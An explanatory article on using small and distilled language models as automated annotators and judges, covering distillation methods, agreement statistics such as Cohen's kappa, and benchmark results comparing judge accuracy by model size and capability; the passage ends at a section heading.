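# Small and distilled language models as annotators: how model capability affects label quality

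## What is a synthetic annotator, and when is it reliable?

Annotation means attaching labels to data. An annotator might mark a product review as positive or negative, judge whether a web page answers a search query, or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Researchers use these labels to train and test software, and to turn large bodies of text into data they can count. People used to do nearly all annotation by hand, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a growing share of it.

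A synthetic annotator is a language model that assigns a label, score or preference that a person would otherwise assign. If its labels evaluate the output of another system, it is also a judge. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which credits Zheng and colleagues with coining "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, treats that role separately because a judge's mistakes carry over into the conclusions about the system under test. Judges are also used to train other models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes using an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score the new model's answers against a reference answer, and using the score as a reward.

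Labels from a large model cost money at scale, so many projects use a smaller one. Small, cheap and distilled are different properties. A small model here means an open model with roughly 14 billion parameters or fewer, where parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. A cheap model has a low price, which depends on more than size. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives April 2026 list prices for 21 judges, in which the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss costs less per input token than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. A distilled model has learned from the outputs of a larger model. A fourth property, capability, is how well a model performs on tasks in general. Capability tends to rise with size, but a recent small model can match an older, larger one.

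### How a model labels an item

A labelling run begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt usually contains an instruction ("decide whether this answer is correct"), a rubric that gives the criteria for each label, the item to label, and a description of the output the researcher wants. Sometimes it also includes a correct answer for comparison. The model then generates text, and a separate program extracts the label from it.

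*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes automated grading as a chain of three functions. A template combines a question, a reference answer and the response to be graded into a prompt. The judge then generates its output, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Finally, a parser applies six extraction rules in order of priority and returns "Correct", "Incorrect" or, if no rule finds a verdict, "Undefined". The prompt asks for a single word under the 10-token limit, and for step-by-step reasoning followed by a verdict in a marked box under the 8,192-token limit.

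The whole chain produces the label, so a change anywhere along it can change the label. Models that always write out their reasoning first would use up all ten tokens before reaching a verdict, so Laddha and colleagues ran those models only under the long limit. Their accuracy formula counts an unparseable output ("Undefined") as a miss, whereas a researcher who dropped such outputs would report a higher accuracy for the same run. The label can also depend on the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the model in principle always takes the most probable token, but at higher settings it can label the same item differently from one run to the next.

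Some pipelines read the label from the model's next-token probabilities instead of parsing its written answer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the researcher can keep the 0.8, which holds more information than "yes" alone. Mistral did something similar when it trained the small models in *Ministral 3* (2026). Its reward model compared two candidate responses, and the training procedure weighted each response by its probability of being preferred.

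Most annotation takes one of three forms.

The simplest annotation task is to assign a category from a fixed list, such as correct or incorrect, toxic or harmless, or relevant or irrelevant. Many such tasks have a right answer.

In scoring, the annotator gives each item a number on a scale. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, Laddha and colleagues had judges score each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A 4 has to mean the same thing on the first summary as on the thousandth, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

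Choosing between two answers avoids that difficulty, since the annotator only has to name the better one or declare a tie. But one answer has to come first in the prompt, and the order can affect the choice. Comparing pairs also takes more labels. Scoring ten systems on one question takes ten labels, while comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the researcher shows each pair in both orders.

### What distillation does

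Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. The term covers at least three procedures, which give the student rather different training for annotation.

Start with the general case, where the aim is a good all-purpose small model. At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The film was", and the teacher gives 0.70 to "good", 0.25 to "fine" and 0.05 to "bad". Ordinary training shows the student only the word that actually came next, say "good", and pushes the student's probability for it towards 1. Distillation shows the student all three numbers. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives the quantity that training minimizes:

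loss = − Σ P_teacher(x | context) × log P_student(x | context)

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. If the student's probabilities equal the teacher's in the film example, the loss is about 0.75 (with natural logarithms), the minimum possible. A student that gives 0.90 to "good" and 0.05 to each of the others has a loss of about 0.97. It correctly ranks "good" first, but its loss is higher because it gives "fine" much less probability than the teacher does. Many reports describe the same objective as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student. The two differ only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, which the student's training cannot change.

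Developers run the teacher over a body of text and record its probabilities at each position. They then run the student over the same text and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss. Recording is the most demanding step, since Mistral's vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens and a full record would hold that many numbers for every token of text. The Gemini Team (2025) reports in *Gemini 2.5* that it approximates the teacher's distribution with a sparse one that covers only k tokens at each position. Developers differ on whether to keep the ordinary objective alongside the teacher's signal. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, combines the two in its case study on distillation, while Mistral trained its students on the KL term alone.

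The student can start as a pruned copy of a larger model. Pruning means cutting out the parts of a model that contribute least. Mistral pruned a 24-billion-parameter model by removing the layers that changed their input least and shrinking the width of the rest, leaving 14 billion parameters. Pruning damages a model, so Mistral then trained the smaller model to match the original's probabilities. It repeated both steps to get from 14 billion parameters to 8 billion and then to 3 billion, using the 24-billion-parameter original as the teacher each time.

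The second procedure uses a teacher's reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks it into three steps: the teacher generates worked solutions to a large set of problems, a filter keeps only the solutions that reach the correct answer, and the student trains on those as if they were ordinary text. The student doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher can belong to another company. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on responses from OpenAI's o3-mini to more than 1.4 million prompts, selected to be at the edge of what Phi-4 could already do. Such training sets consist mostly of mathematics, science and coding, and skill at those may not carry over to grading an essay.

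In the third procedure, the student learns only to label. A researcher collects items similar to those that need labels, has the teacher label them, perhaps with a short written justification, and trains a small model to give the same labels. This produces a distilled judge, which may be useless at everything else. Because the judge is trained to match the teacher's labels, it also learns from the teacher's mistakes. JudgeLM and Prometheus 2 are well-known models trained specifically to grade.

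Llama 3.2 3B was distilled, but not for grading, so a study that uses it to grade essays without further training is not testing a distilled judge.

### Which models have a known teacher

Developers of open models usually say how they distilled their small models. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* announcement (2024), the company pruned the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B, then used the logits of the 8B and 70B models as training targets. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The Qwen Team trained its small Qwen3 models in two phases. They first trained on responses that larger models had written. Then each small model wrote its own responses, and training moved its logits towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B on that text. The second phase gives the small model practice on the kind of text it will produce itself, including its mistakes. *Qwen3-VL Technical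 Report* (2025) describes the same approach for the family's small image-reading models.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek's large reasoning model. The largest of these distilled models has 70 billion parameters, so distilled models are not always small. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) also describes a distillation step in training the reasoning-enhanced version of Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini.

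It is harder to tell whether a closed model is distilled. Google discloses the most of the large providers. It reports distillation for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below and for their 1.5 predecessors, and its first *Gemini* (2023) report described the on-device Nano models as distilled from larger ones. For OpenAI's cheaper models, the evidence is second-hand. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual errors by outside researchers, lists GPT-5.4 mini and nano as distilled, along with Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. This may well be right, but it is weaker evidence than a statement from the developer. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, both common choices as judges, should be described only as their providers' cheaper models.

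| Model | Parameters | Teacher | What the student learned from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 1 and 3 billion | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Logits, after pruning | Meta |
| Ministral 3 (base models) | 3, 8 and 14 billion | Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion) | Logits, after pruning | *Ministral 3* |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, and 30B-A3B | 0.6 to 30 billion | Larger Qwen3 models | Responses, then logits | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
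| Gemini 2.5, Flash size and below | Not stated | Not named | Token probabilities | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Gemini Nano | 1.8 and 3.25 billion | Larger Gemini models | Not specified | *Gemini* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.5 to 70 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | Reasoning traces | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | o3-mini | Reasoning traces | Abdin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini and nano | Not stated | Not named | Outside classification only | *The Future of Facts* |

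The term "distilled" is best kept for a smaller model that a developer deliberately trains on the outputs of a particular larger one. Developers now train most models partly on text that other models wrote. The Qwen Team, for example, reports trillions of such tokens in Qwen3's training data, many of them from the older Qwen2.5 models. If all such training counted as distillation, even the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 flagship would be a distilled model, and the term would be too broad to be useful.

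### Accuracy, stability and fairness

Knowing how a developer made a model does not settle whether its labels are any good, and "good" can mean several things.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the annotator's label matches a trusted label, which comes from a person or a program and is treated as correct. Accuracy is straightforward to measure when a program can check the answer. For example, Laddha and colleagues compare numbers after normalizing their format, test mathematical expressions for equivalence, and match letters on multiple-choice questions. When only people can judge, the trusted label reflects their disagreements, and on matters of taste it may be no more than a majority opinion.

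Sometimes the reference is another model. Laddha and colleagues compared small judges with two very large ones at scoring conversations from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chatbot questions. Abdin and colleagues used a strong model's most frequent answer as a stand-in for the correct one when choosing training problems that had no verified solution. Both shortcuts are reasonable, but agreement with a larger model measures resemblance to that model, which equals accuracy only to the extent that the larger model is right.

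Stability is how little the labels change when something irrelevant changes, such as the run, the wording of the prompt, or the order of two answers. Norman and colleagues separate several measures of it. Test–retest reliability compares a judge's verdicts across repeated runs on the same items. The position flip rate is the fraction of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers trade places. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect test–retest reliability, but its verdict changes on every pair when the answers are swapped.

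Stability alone is not evidence of accuracy, since an annotator that labels every web page "relevant" is perfectly stable. Instability can be easier to correct than consistent error. If a judge labels an item correctly on 80% of independent runs, the majority vote of three runs is correct about 90% of the time. If it is correct on only 20% of runs, voting lowers its accuracy to about 10%.

A judge's overall accuracy can also hide unfairness between the systems being compared. Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions and each gets 70 right. A judge grades all 200 answers and makes 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is 90%. If it wrongly passes five answers and wrongly fails five for each chatbot, both still score 70 and the comparison is correct. If all 20 mistakes are wrong answers passed for the first chatbot, the judge's accuracy is still 90%, but the first chatbot scores 90 and the second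 70, so the first wrongly appears better.

The usual biases are position bias, a preference for answers in a particular position; verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers regardless of quality; and self-enhancement bias, a model's preference for its own outputs. Norman and colleagues measure position bias by showing every pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins is from 0.5. They measure verbosity bias by correlating the difference in length between the answers with the verdict. Showing both orders also keeps position bias from favouring one system, because each system gets the preferred position equally often. Verbosity and self-enhancement biases are harder to correct because length and authorship are properties of the answers themselves.

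### Agreement beyond chance

The commonest figure in reports on annotators is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand and easy to overrate, because two annotators who paid no attention to the items would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

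To calculate chance agreement, you multiply the two annotators' rates of using each label, then add up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a model each label 200 web pages "relevant" or "irrelevant" and agree on 85% of them. If each calls half the pages relevant, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which most researchers would find acceptable.

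Now suppose that each of them calls 90% of the pages relevant. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. The person and the model agree on 165 relevant pages and 5 irrelevant ones, and they disagree on 30. The model caught only 5 of the 20 pages that the person marked irrelevant, so it is close to worthless for finding irrelevant pages, despite the 85% raw agreement. A program that labeled every page relevant would reach 90% raw agreement with the person and a kappa of 0.

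(Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The formula gives the opposite: when two annotators use the labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest with an even split.)

Kappa is less reliable when one label is rare, because it then depends heavily on a few items. If the person and the model had agreed on 10 irrelevant pages instead of 5, with each still marking 20 pages irrelevant, kappa would have been 0.44. A kappa from a small, lopsided test set therefore has a wide margin of error, and kappas from data sets with very different label proportions are hard to compare.

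Later sections use three related measures. Fleiss' kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more annotators who assign categories. Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of annotators, works with missing labels, and can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items.

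Rank correlation compares only the order of items, so a judge that rates every summary exactly one point higher than a person does has a perfect rank correlation with that person without matching a single score. This is harmless for finding the best summary, but a serious problem if every summary scoring above 3 goes out to readers. A judge can also be unreliable on individual items and still put ten systems in the right order, because many of its errors cancel over hundreds of items.

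## How much does label accuracy rise with model size and capability?

In a large study from June 2026, Laddha and colleagues found a 4-billion-parameter judge within two points of the best 14-billion-parameter one. In another large study from the same month, Norman and colleagues found that the kappa of a provider's cheaper model can be more than a third lower than that of its larger model. Both results are probably right, because the judges in the first study could see the correct answer, while those in the second mostly had to work out which answer was better.

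### Checking an answer against a reference

Laddha and colleagues had Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B each answer 32,412 questions from eight datasets. Three datasets cover mathematics, two cover multiple-choice science, and three test commonsense and general reasoning. Each of 16 judges then graded all 64,824 answers. The grading prompt included the correct answer and told the judge to consider only whether the final answer matched it.

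| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy with 10 tokens (%) | Accuracy with up to 8,192 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 43.15 | 65.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 79.76 | 81.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 86.79 | 83.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 77.45 | 86.62 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.92 | 76.37 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.11 | 85.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 87.56 | 87.81 |
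| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 88.96 | 87.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 89.51 | 87.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.22 | 87.61 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.55 | 87.17 |

Most of the gain in label accuracy comes at small model sizes. On ten-token verdicts, going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters adds 16 points within the Qwen3 family, while going from 4 to 14 billion adds only two. Size is also a poor guide to accuracy across families. Qwen3 1.7B beats Qwen2.5 7B on ten-token verdicts, and Phi-4-mini beats Llama 3.1 8B with less than half the parameters.

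A program that labelled every answer "Correct" would score roughly 70%, because the two models that answered the questions were right 82.3% and 63.3% of the time, averaged over the datasets. Qwen3 0.6B does no better than this baseline with ten tokens, and Llama 3.2 1B does far worse. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, about 89% of the answers were right, but Llama's accuracy was 31.5%, so it can have accepted at most slightly more than a third of the right answers. A respectable average can also hide a score below the baseline. Qwen2.5 7B scored 95.9% on mathematics but 58.7% on general reasoning, where labelling every answer "Correct" would have scored about 65%.

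For the three best judges, 60 to 65% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted. If about 30% of answers were wrong, Phi-4 accepted around a fifth of the wrong ones. That matters a lot to anyone using a judge as a filter, and the 89.55% figure doesn't show it.

The scores may understate how accurate the best judges are, though. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense, Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B and two reasoning versions of Phi-4 all scored between 79.3% and 79.8% with the long limit. The program that supplied the trusted labels may have misread some of the answers, in which case every competent judge would be marked wrong on the same items. This seems at least as likely as the explanation Laddha and colleagues give, which is that the questions demand commonsense, because the prompt gave the judge the correct option and comparing two options takes very little commonsense.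 The voting results also fit mislabeling. All ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%, so the judges must share most of their errors, although they could also simply have the same weaknesses. If the labels are at fault, they limit how high any judge can score and so shrink the measured differences between a 4-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model.

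Laddha and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off between 4 and 14 billion parameters when the judge was given the correct answer. They conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models, but they tested no proprietary judges, for reasons of cost and reproducibility, and no judge above 14 billion parameters. It is unknown how a much larger judge would have done on the same answers.

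### Ten tokens or a long explanation

In this study, whether a judge did better with room to reason depended on the task and, it seems, on the judge.

Thirteen of the 16 judges ran under both the ten-token and the 8,192-token limits. Eight of the 13 were more accurate on mathematics with the lower limit, and eight were more accurate on general reasoning with the higher one. Those majorities are small, but accuracy changed substantially for some judges. When Qwen3 4B could reason first under the higher limit, its accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 96.01% to 85.50% under the higher limit on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K.

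Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B's new errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong final result. When the judge reasoned at length, it followed the working step by step, judged it plausible, and accepted the result. With ten tokens, it could only compare two numbers, which was all the task required.

The team argues that the type of task, and not the capability of the judge, decides whether reasoning helps. Their averages suggest that capability matters too. Seven judges scored below 85% with ten tokens, and six of them improved under the long limit. Of the six that scored above 85%, five got worse, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points. A weak judge may need the extra tokens to do the comparison at all, whereas a strong one has little left to gain and some chance of talking itself out of a correct verdict. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. For the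 Qwen3 models the long limit also switched on the built-in reasoning mode and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6.)

A short verdict from a 4-billion-parameter model is hard to improve on for checking answers against a key, at least in mathematics, but most annotation tasks have no answer key.

### Choosing the better answer without a reference

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments across three benchmarks. In each benchmark, the judge picks the better of two answers. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, who could also declare a tie. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

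The third benchmark, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), has 350 pairs and is the hardest. It uses difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all with answers that a program can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Because the same model wrote both, they are similar in style, so a judge can't use style to pick the right one.

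The kappas below compare models from the same provider.

| Model | JudgeBench | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.489 | 0.879 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.782 | 0.484 | 0.871 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.653 | 0.435 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.606 | 0.457 | 0.879 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.798 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.795 |
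| GPT-4o | 0.309 | 0.451 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.325 | 0.396 | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 | 0.447 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.578 | 0.437 | 0.817 |

On JudgeBench, GPT-5.4 and its mini version differ by 0.234 in kappa, and the three Claude models rank in order of price. The GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 pairs each differ by only about 0.02, well within the margin of error of roughly ±0.09 for a kappa near 0.5 on 350 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only cheaper model here whose developer says it is distilled, and it scored about the same as its larger counterpart, but one pair is too little evidence for a conclusion about distillation.

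Another reason GPT-4o scores just below GPT-4o mini is that JudgeBench consists of questions GPT-4o answered inconsistently, which puts it at a disadvantage. To check for this effect, Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini, 56.6% to 50.0%, when the prompt had the judge write its own answer first.

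Model generation matters at least as much as the choice between a full and a mini version. Scores for OpenAI's main models rose from 0.309 (GPT-4o) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1) to 0.606 (GPT-5.4), and GPT-4.1 mini scored well above the older, more expensive GPT-4o. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.283, while Qwen3 8B, about a ninth the size, reached 0.289. Choosing a bigger model is therefore likely to help only if it is also more capable.

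All these scores come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering. Norman and colleagues switched off or tightly limited built-in reasoning in most models that have it, to keep the judges comparable. They list no such limit for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, which may partly explain why these models scored higher than GPT-5.4, at 0.687 and 0.715 respectively. Reasoning helped in the earlier tests by Tan and colleagues, where OpenAI's o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the same prompt. The gap between GPT-5.4 and its mini version might be quite different with reasoning switched on.

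In the older results, accuracy also rose steadily with size within one family. Llama 3.1 scored 40.9% with 8 billion parameters, 52.3% with 70 billion and 56.9% with 405 billion. Even the 8-billion model scored above chance. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline, but they showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would score only 25%.

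### What MT-Bench hides

The 21 judges differ much less on MT-Bench, where their kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511, than on JudgeBench, where they range from 0.271 to 0.875. On MT-Bench alone, the choice of model would seem hardly to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 0.093 on JudgeBench but by only 0.005 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, although their JudgeBench scores differ widely. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

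This is probably because of how the benchmarks are labeled. MT-Bench records which answer a person preferred, and people disagree about that. A judge can't agree with human preferences much more closely than people agree with one another, so beyond a certain level extra capability adds little to the score. JudgeBench has a right answer for every pair, so a better judge can keep scoring higher. RewardBench falls in between. GPT-4o scores clearly higher than GPT-4o mini (0.745 against 0.622), but the three Claude models are within 0.008 of each other because they are all close to the top.

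The low MT-Bench kappas look strange next to the raw agreement, which is between 79% and 85% for every judge. Norman and colleagues make this gap one of their main findings. They write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they explain it by chance agreement of about one third, as three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie) would produce. The formula for kappa doesn't bear this out:

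(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71. That could happen only if both the people and the judge used one label for more than 80% of the pairs.

A better explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The raw agreement leaves out every pair that the human expert called a tie, and the kappa appears to include them. Take 100 pairs of which people call 20 a tie and split the rest evenly. A judge that never declares a tie, picks each position half the time, and agrees with people on 85% of the other 80 pairs is right on 68 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, which gives

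kappa = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

That is almost exactly the reported figure. The 20% is a plausible assumption, though the share would have to be somewhat higher if the judge correctly labeled some ties. If the ties were left out of both measures, kappa would be 0.70. So in this example, the correction for chance accounts for 15 points of the gap and the ties account for the other 23.

The comparison between models still holds despite this, because every judge's kappa is calculated on the same items. But 85% agreement doesn't, in general, fall to 0.48 after correcting for chance. The judges seem to be decent at picking the answer that people prefer but bad at noticing when people have no preference. That weakness matters more to a researcher who needs ties labelled than to one who only wants to know which of two systems is better.

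### Why the reference makes the difference

Both June 2026 studies tested Qwen3 8B, without built-in reasoning in the runs compared here. With the correct answer in the prompt, it graded 88.96% of answers correctly, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7. On JudgeBench, it picked the right answer 64.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.289, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A judge with a reference has to compare two answers, but a judge without one has to know or work out which answer is right, and that is close to solving the problem. Tan and colleagues compared judging with solving by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. Overall, GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly, and Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at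 judging than solving, with 47.1% against 40.3%. In mathematics, all four models were better at judging than solving, presumably because a slip in a derivation is easier to spot than to avoid. The reverse was true in coding, where Sonnet solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly.

If judging an answer without a reference is about as hard as solving the question, more capable models should be better judges on questions that are hard for them. A reference answer removes most of that advantage, because even a 4-billion-parameter model can match an answer of 42 to a reference of 42.

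JudgeBench questions are also much harder than GSM8K questions, so the reference is not the only difference between the two studies. The first study allows a cleaner comparison, because Laddha and colleagues also had their judges score summaries from SummEval, using a prompt that contained the source article and the summary but no reference answer. Under the long token limit, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.05 for Qwen3 0.6B, 0.22 for 1.7B, 0.43 for 4B, 0.45 for 8B and 0.49 for 14B. The correlation more than doubled from 1.7B to 14B, while accuracy at checking answers rose by two points over the same range and with the same token limit.

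Even there, most of the improvement comes before 4 billion parameters. On MT-Bench conversations, which the judges scored one at a time, the correlation kept rising, from 0.43 at 4 billion to 0.55 at 14 billion. But that test has only 80 conversations, and the judges' scores were compared with those of two very large models, not people. Neither team ran the decisive experiment, which would have the same judges grade the same answers with and without the reference.

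### When there is no right answer to find

The questions in JudgeBench have right answers, even though the judge can't see them. Some of the labels that researchers would most like to automate, such as whether a piece of research is worth doing, have no right answer. Greater model capability has so far improved labels on that question very little.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts.

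Most of the work went into getting meaningful labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had not covered. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated the 77% by comparing the final labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

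The other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing would produce. With only 92 pairs, that range is wide, from about 40% to 60%, and Fable 5 is only just outside it. The true uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. These results are therefore too uncertain to rank the judges, but they make it unlikely that any of the models came near the human figure.

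Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and it was the only model to improve both when it compared proposals directly and when it scored them one at a time. Baig and colleagues also found that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models had the same instructions as the researchers not to dwell on this, but it drove 42% of their written justifications when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. If this result holds up, part of the shortfall comes from the weight models give this criterion, and a better prompt might recover that part.

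A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The ten-minute estimate matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. An expert with a day to spend or a model with tools might reach different verdicts. The benchmark therefore compares quick judgments with other quick judgments, though a lot of annotation is also done quickly.

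A different benchmark with a confusingly similar name gives slightly more hopeful results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces TASTE-Bench, in which models choose between two candidates partway through a long task. It compares 11 models' results with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Better coders tended to be better judges, but the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.04 (almost no relationship) to 0.89 (a very strong one). For the engineering questions alone, it runs from −0.30 to 0.79. A model's rank could differ widely between the two tests, with DeepSeek V4 Flash fifth at coding and tenth at judging, and GPT-5.5 eighth at coding and second at judging.

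## What does a small model learn from a larger model's labels?

The small judges described so far were general-purpose models not trained to grade. A small model trained on a larger model's labels can match the larger model on the kind of item it was trained on, and occasionally do slightly better, at a small fraction of the price. It learns much less about grading in general, so a change of task or format can remove most of the benefit.

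### How to train a distilled judge

After a teacher labels the items, developers usually discard labels that look wrong, train the student on the rest, and test it on items it has not seen. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, took 105,000 tasks from public instruction sets and collected answers from 11 open models. GPT-4 scored two randomly drawn answers to each task and explained its scores. The labels cost about $4,000. Zhu and colleagues kept 5,000 tasks for testing and used the rest to train three sizes of Vicuna, an early open chatbot. The student writes its two scores before its reasons, so a user who only wants the scores can stop it early.

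The student learned, in part, to answer in the right format. Training reduced the share of test questions on which the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna failed to produce a pair of scores from 77% to zero.

Agreement with GPT-4 rose with both student size and the amount of training data. A 7-billion-parameter student's agreement rose from 75.9% after 3,500 examples to 83.7% after 100,000. A 33-billion-parameter student reached 85.4% with only 3,500 examples and 90.1% with all 100,000. The nearly fivefold increase in student size therefore helped more here than the nearly thirtyfold increase in data. Zhu and colleagues compare the 90.1% with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but the first figure measures how well a student copies its teacher on familiar material, while the second measures how often people share a preference.

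They also found that a student trained without reference answers got worse when the prompt included one. Its agreement with GPT-4 fell from 75.9% to 73.1%, although the reference should have made the job easier. Training on a mix of examples with and without references fixed this. Similarly, adding a copy of each training example with the two answers swapped reduced position bias. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 73.5% to 78.9%.

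Two other judges from the same period were built differently. PandaLM is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on GPT-3.5's choices between pairs of answers. According to Zhu and colleagues, people labelled only the test items, although Tan and colleagues describe the training labels as human. Prometheus is a Llama 2 model trained to score one answer at a time, using tasks, answers, scores and thousands of grading criteria written by GPT-4.

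### Good on their own tests

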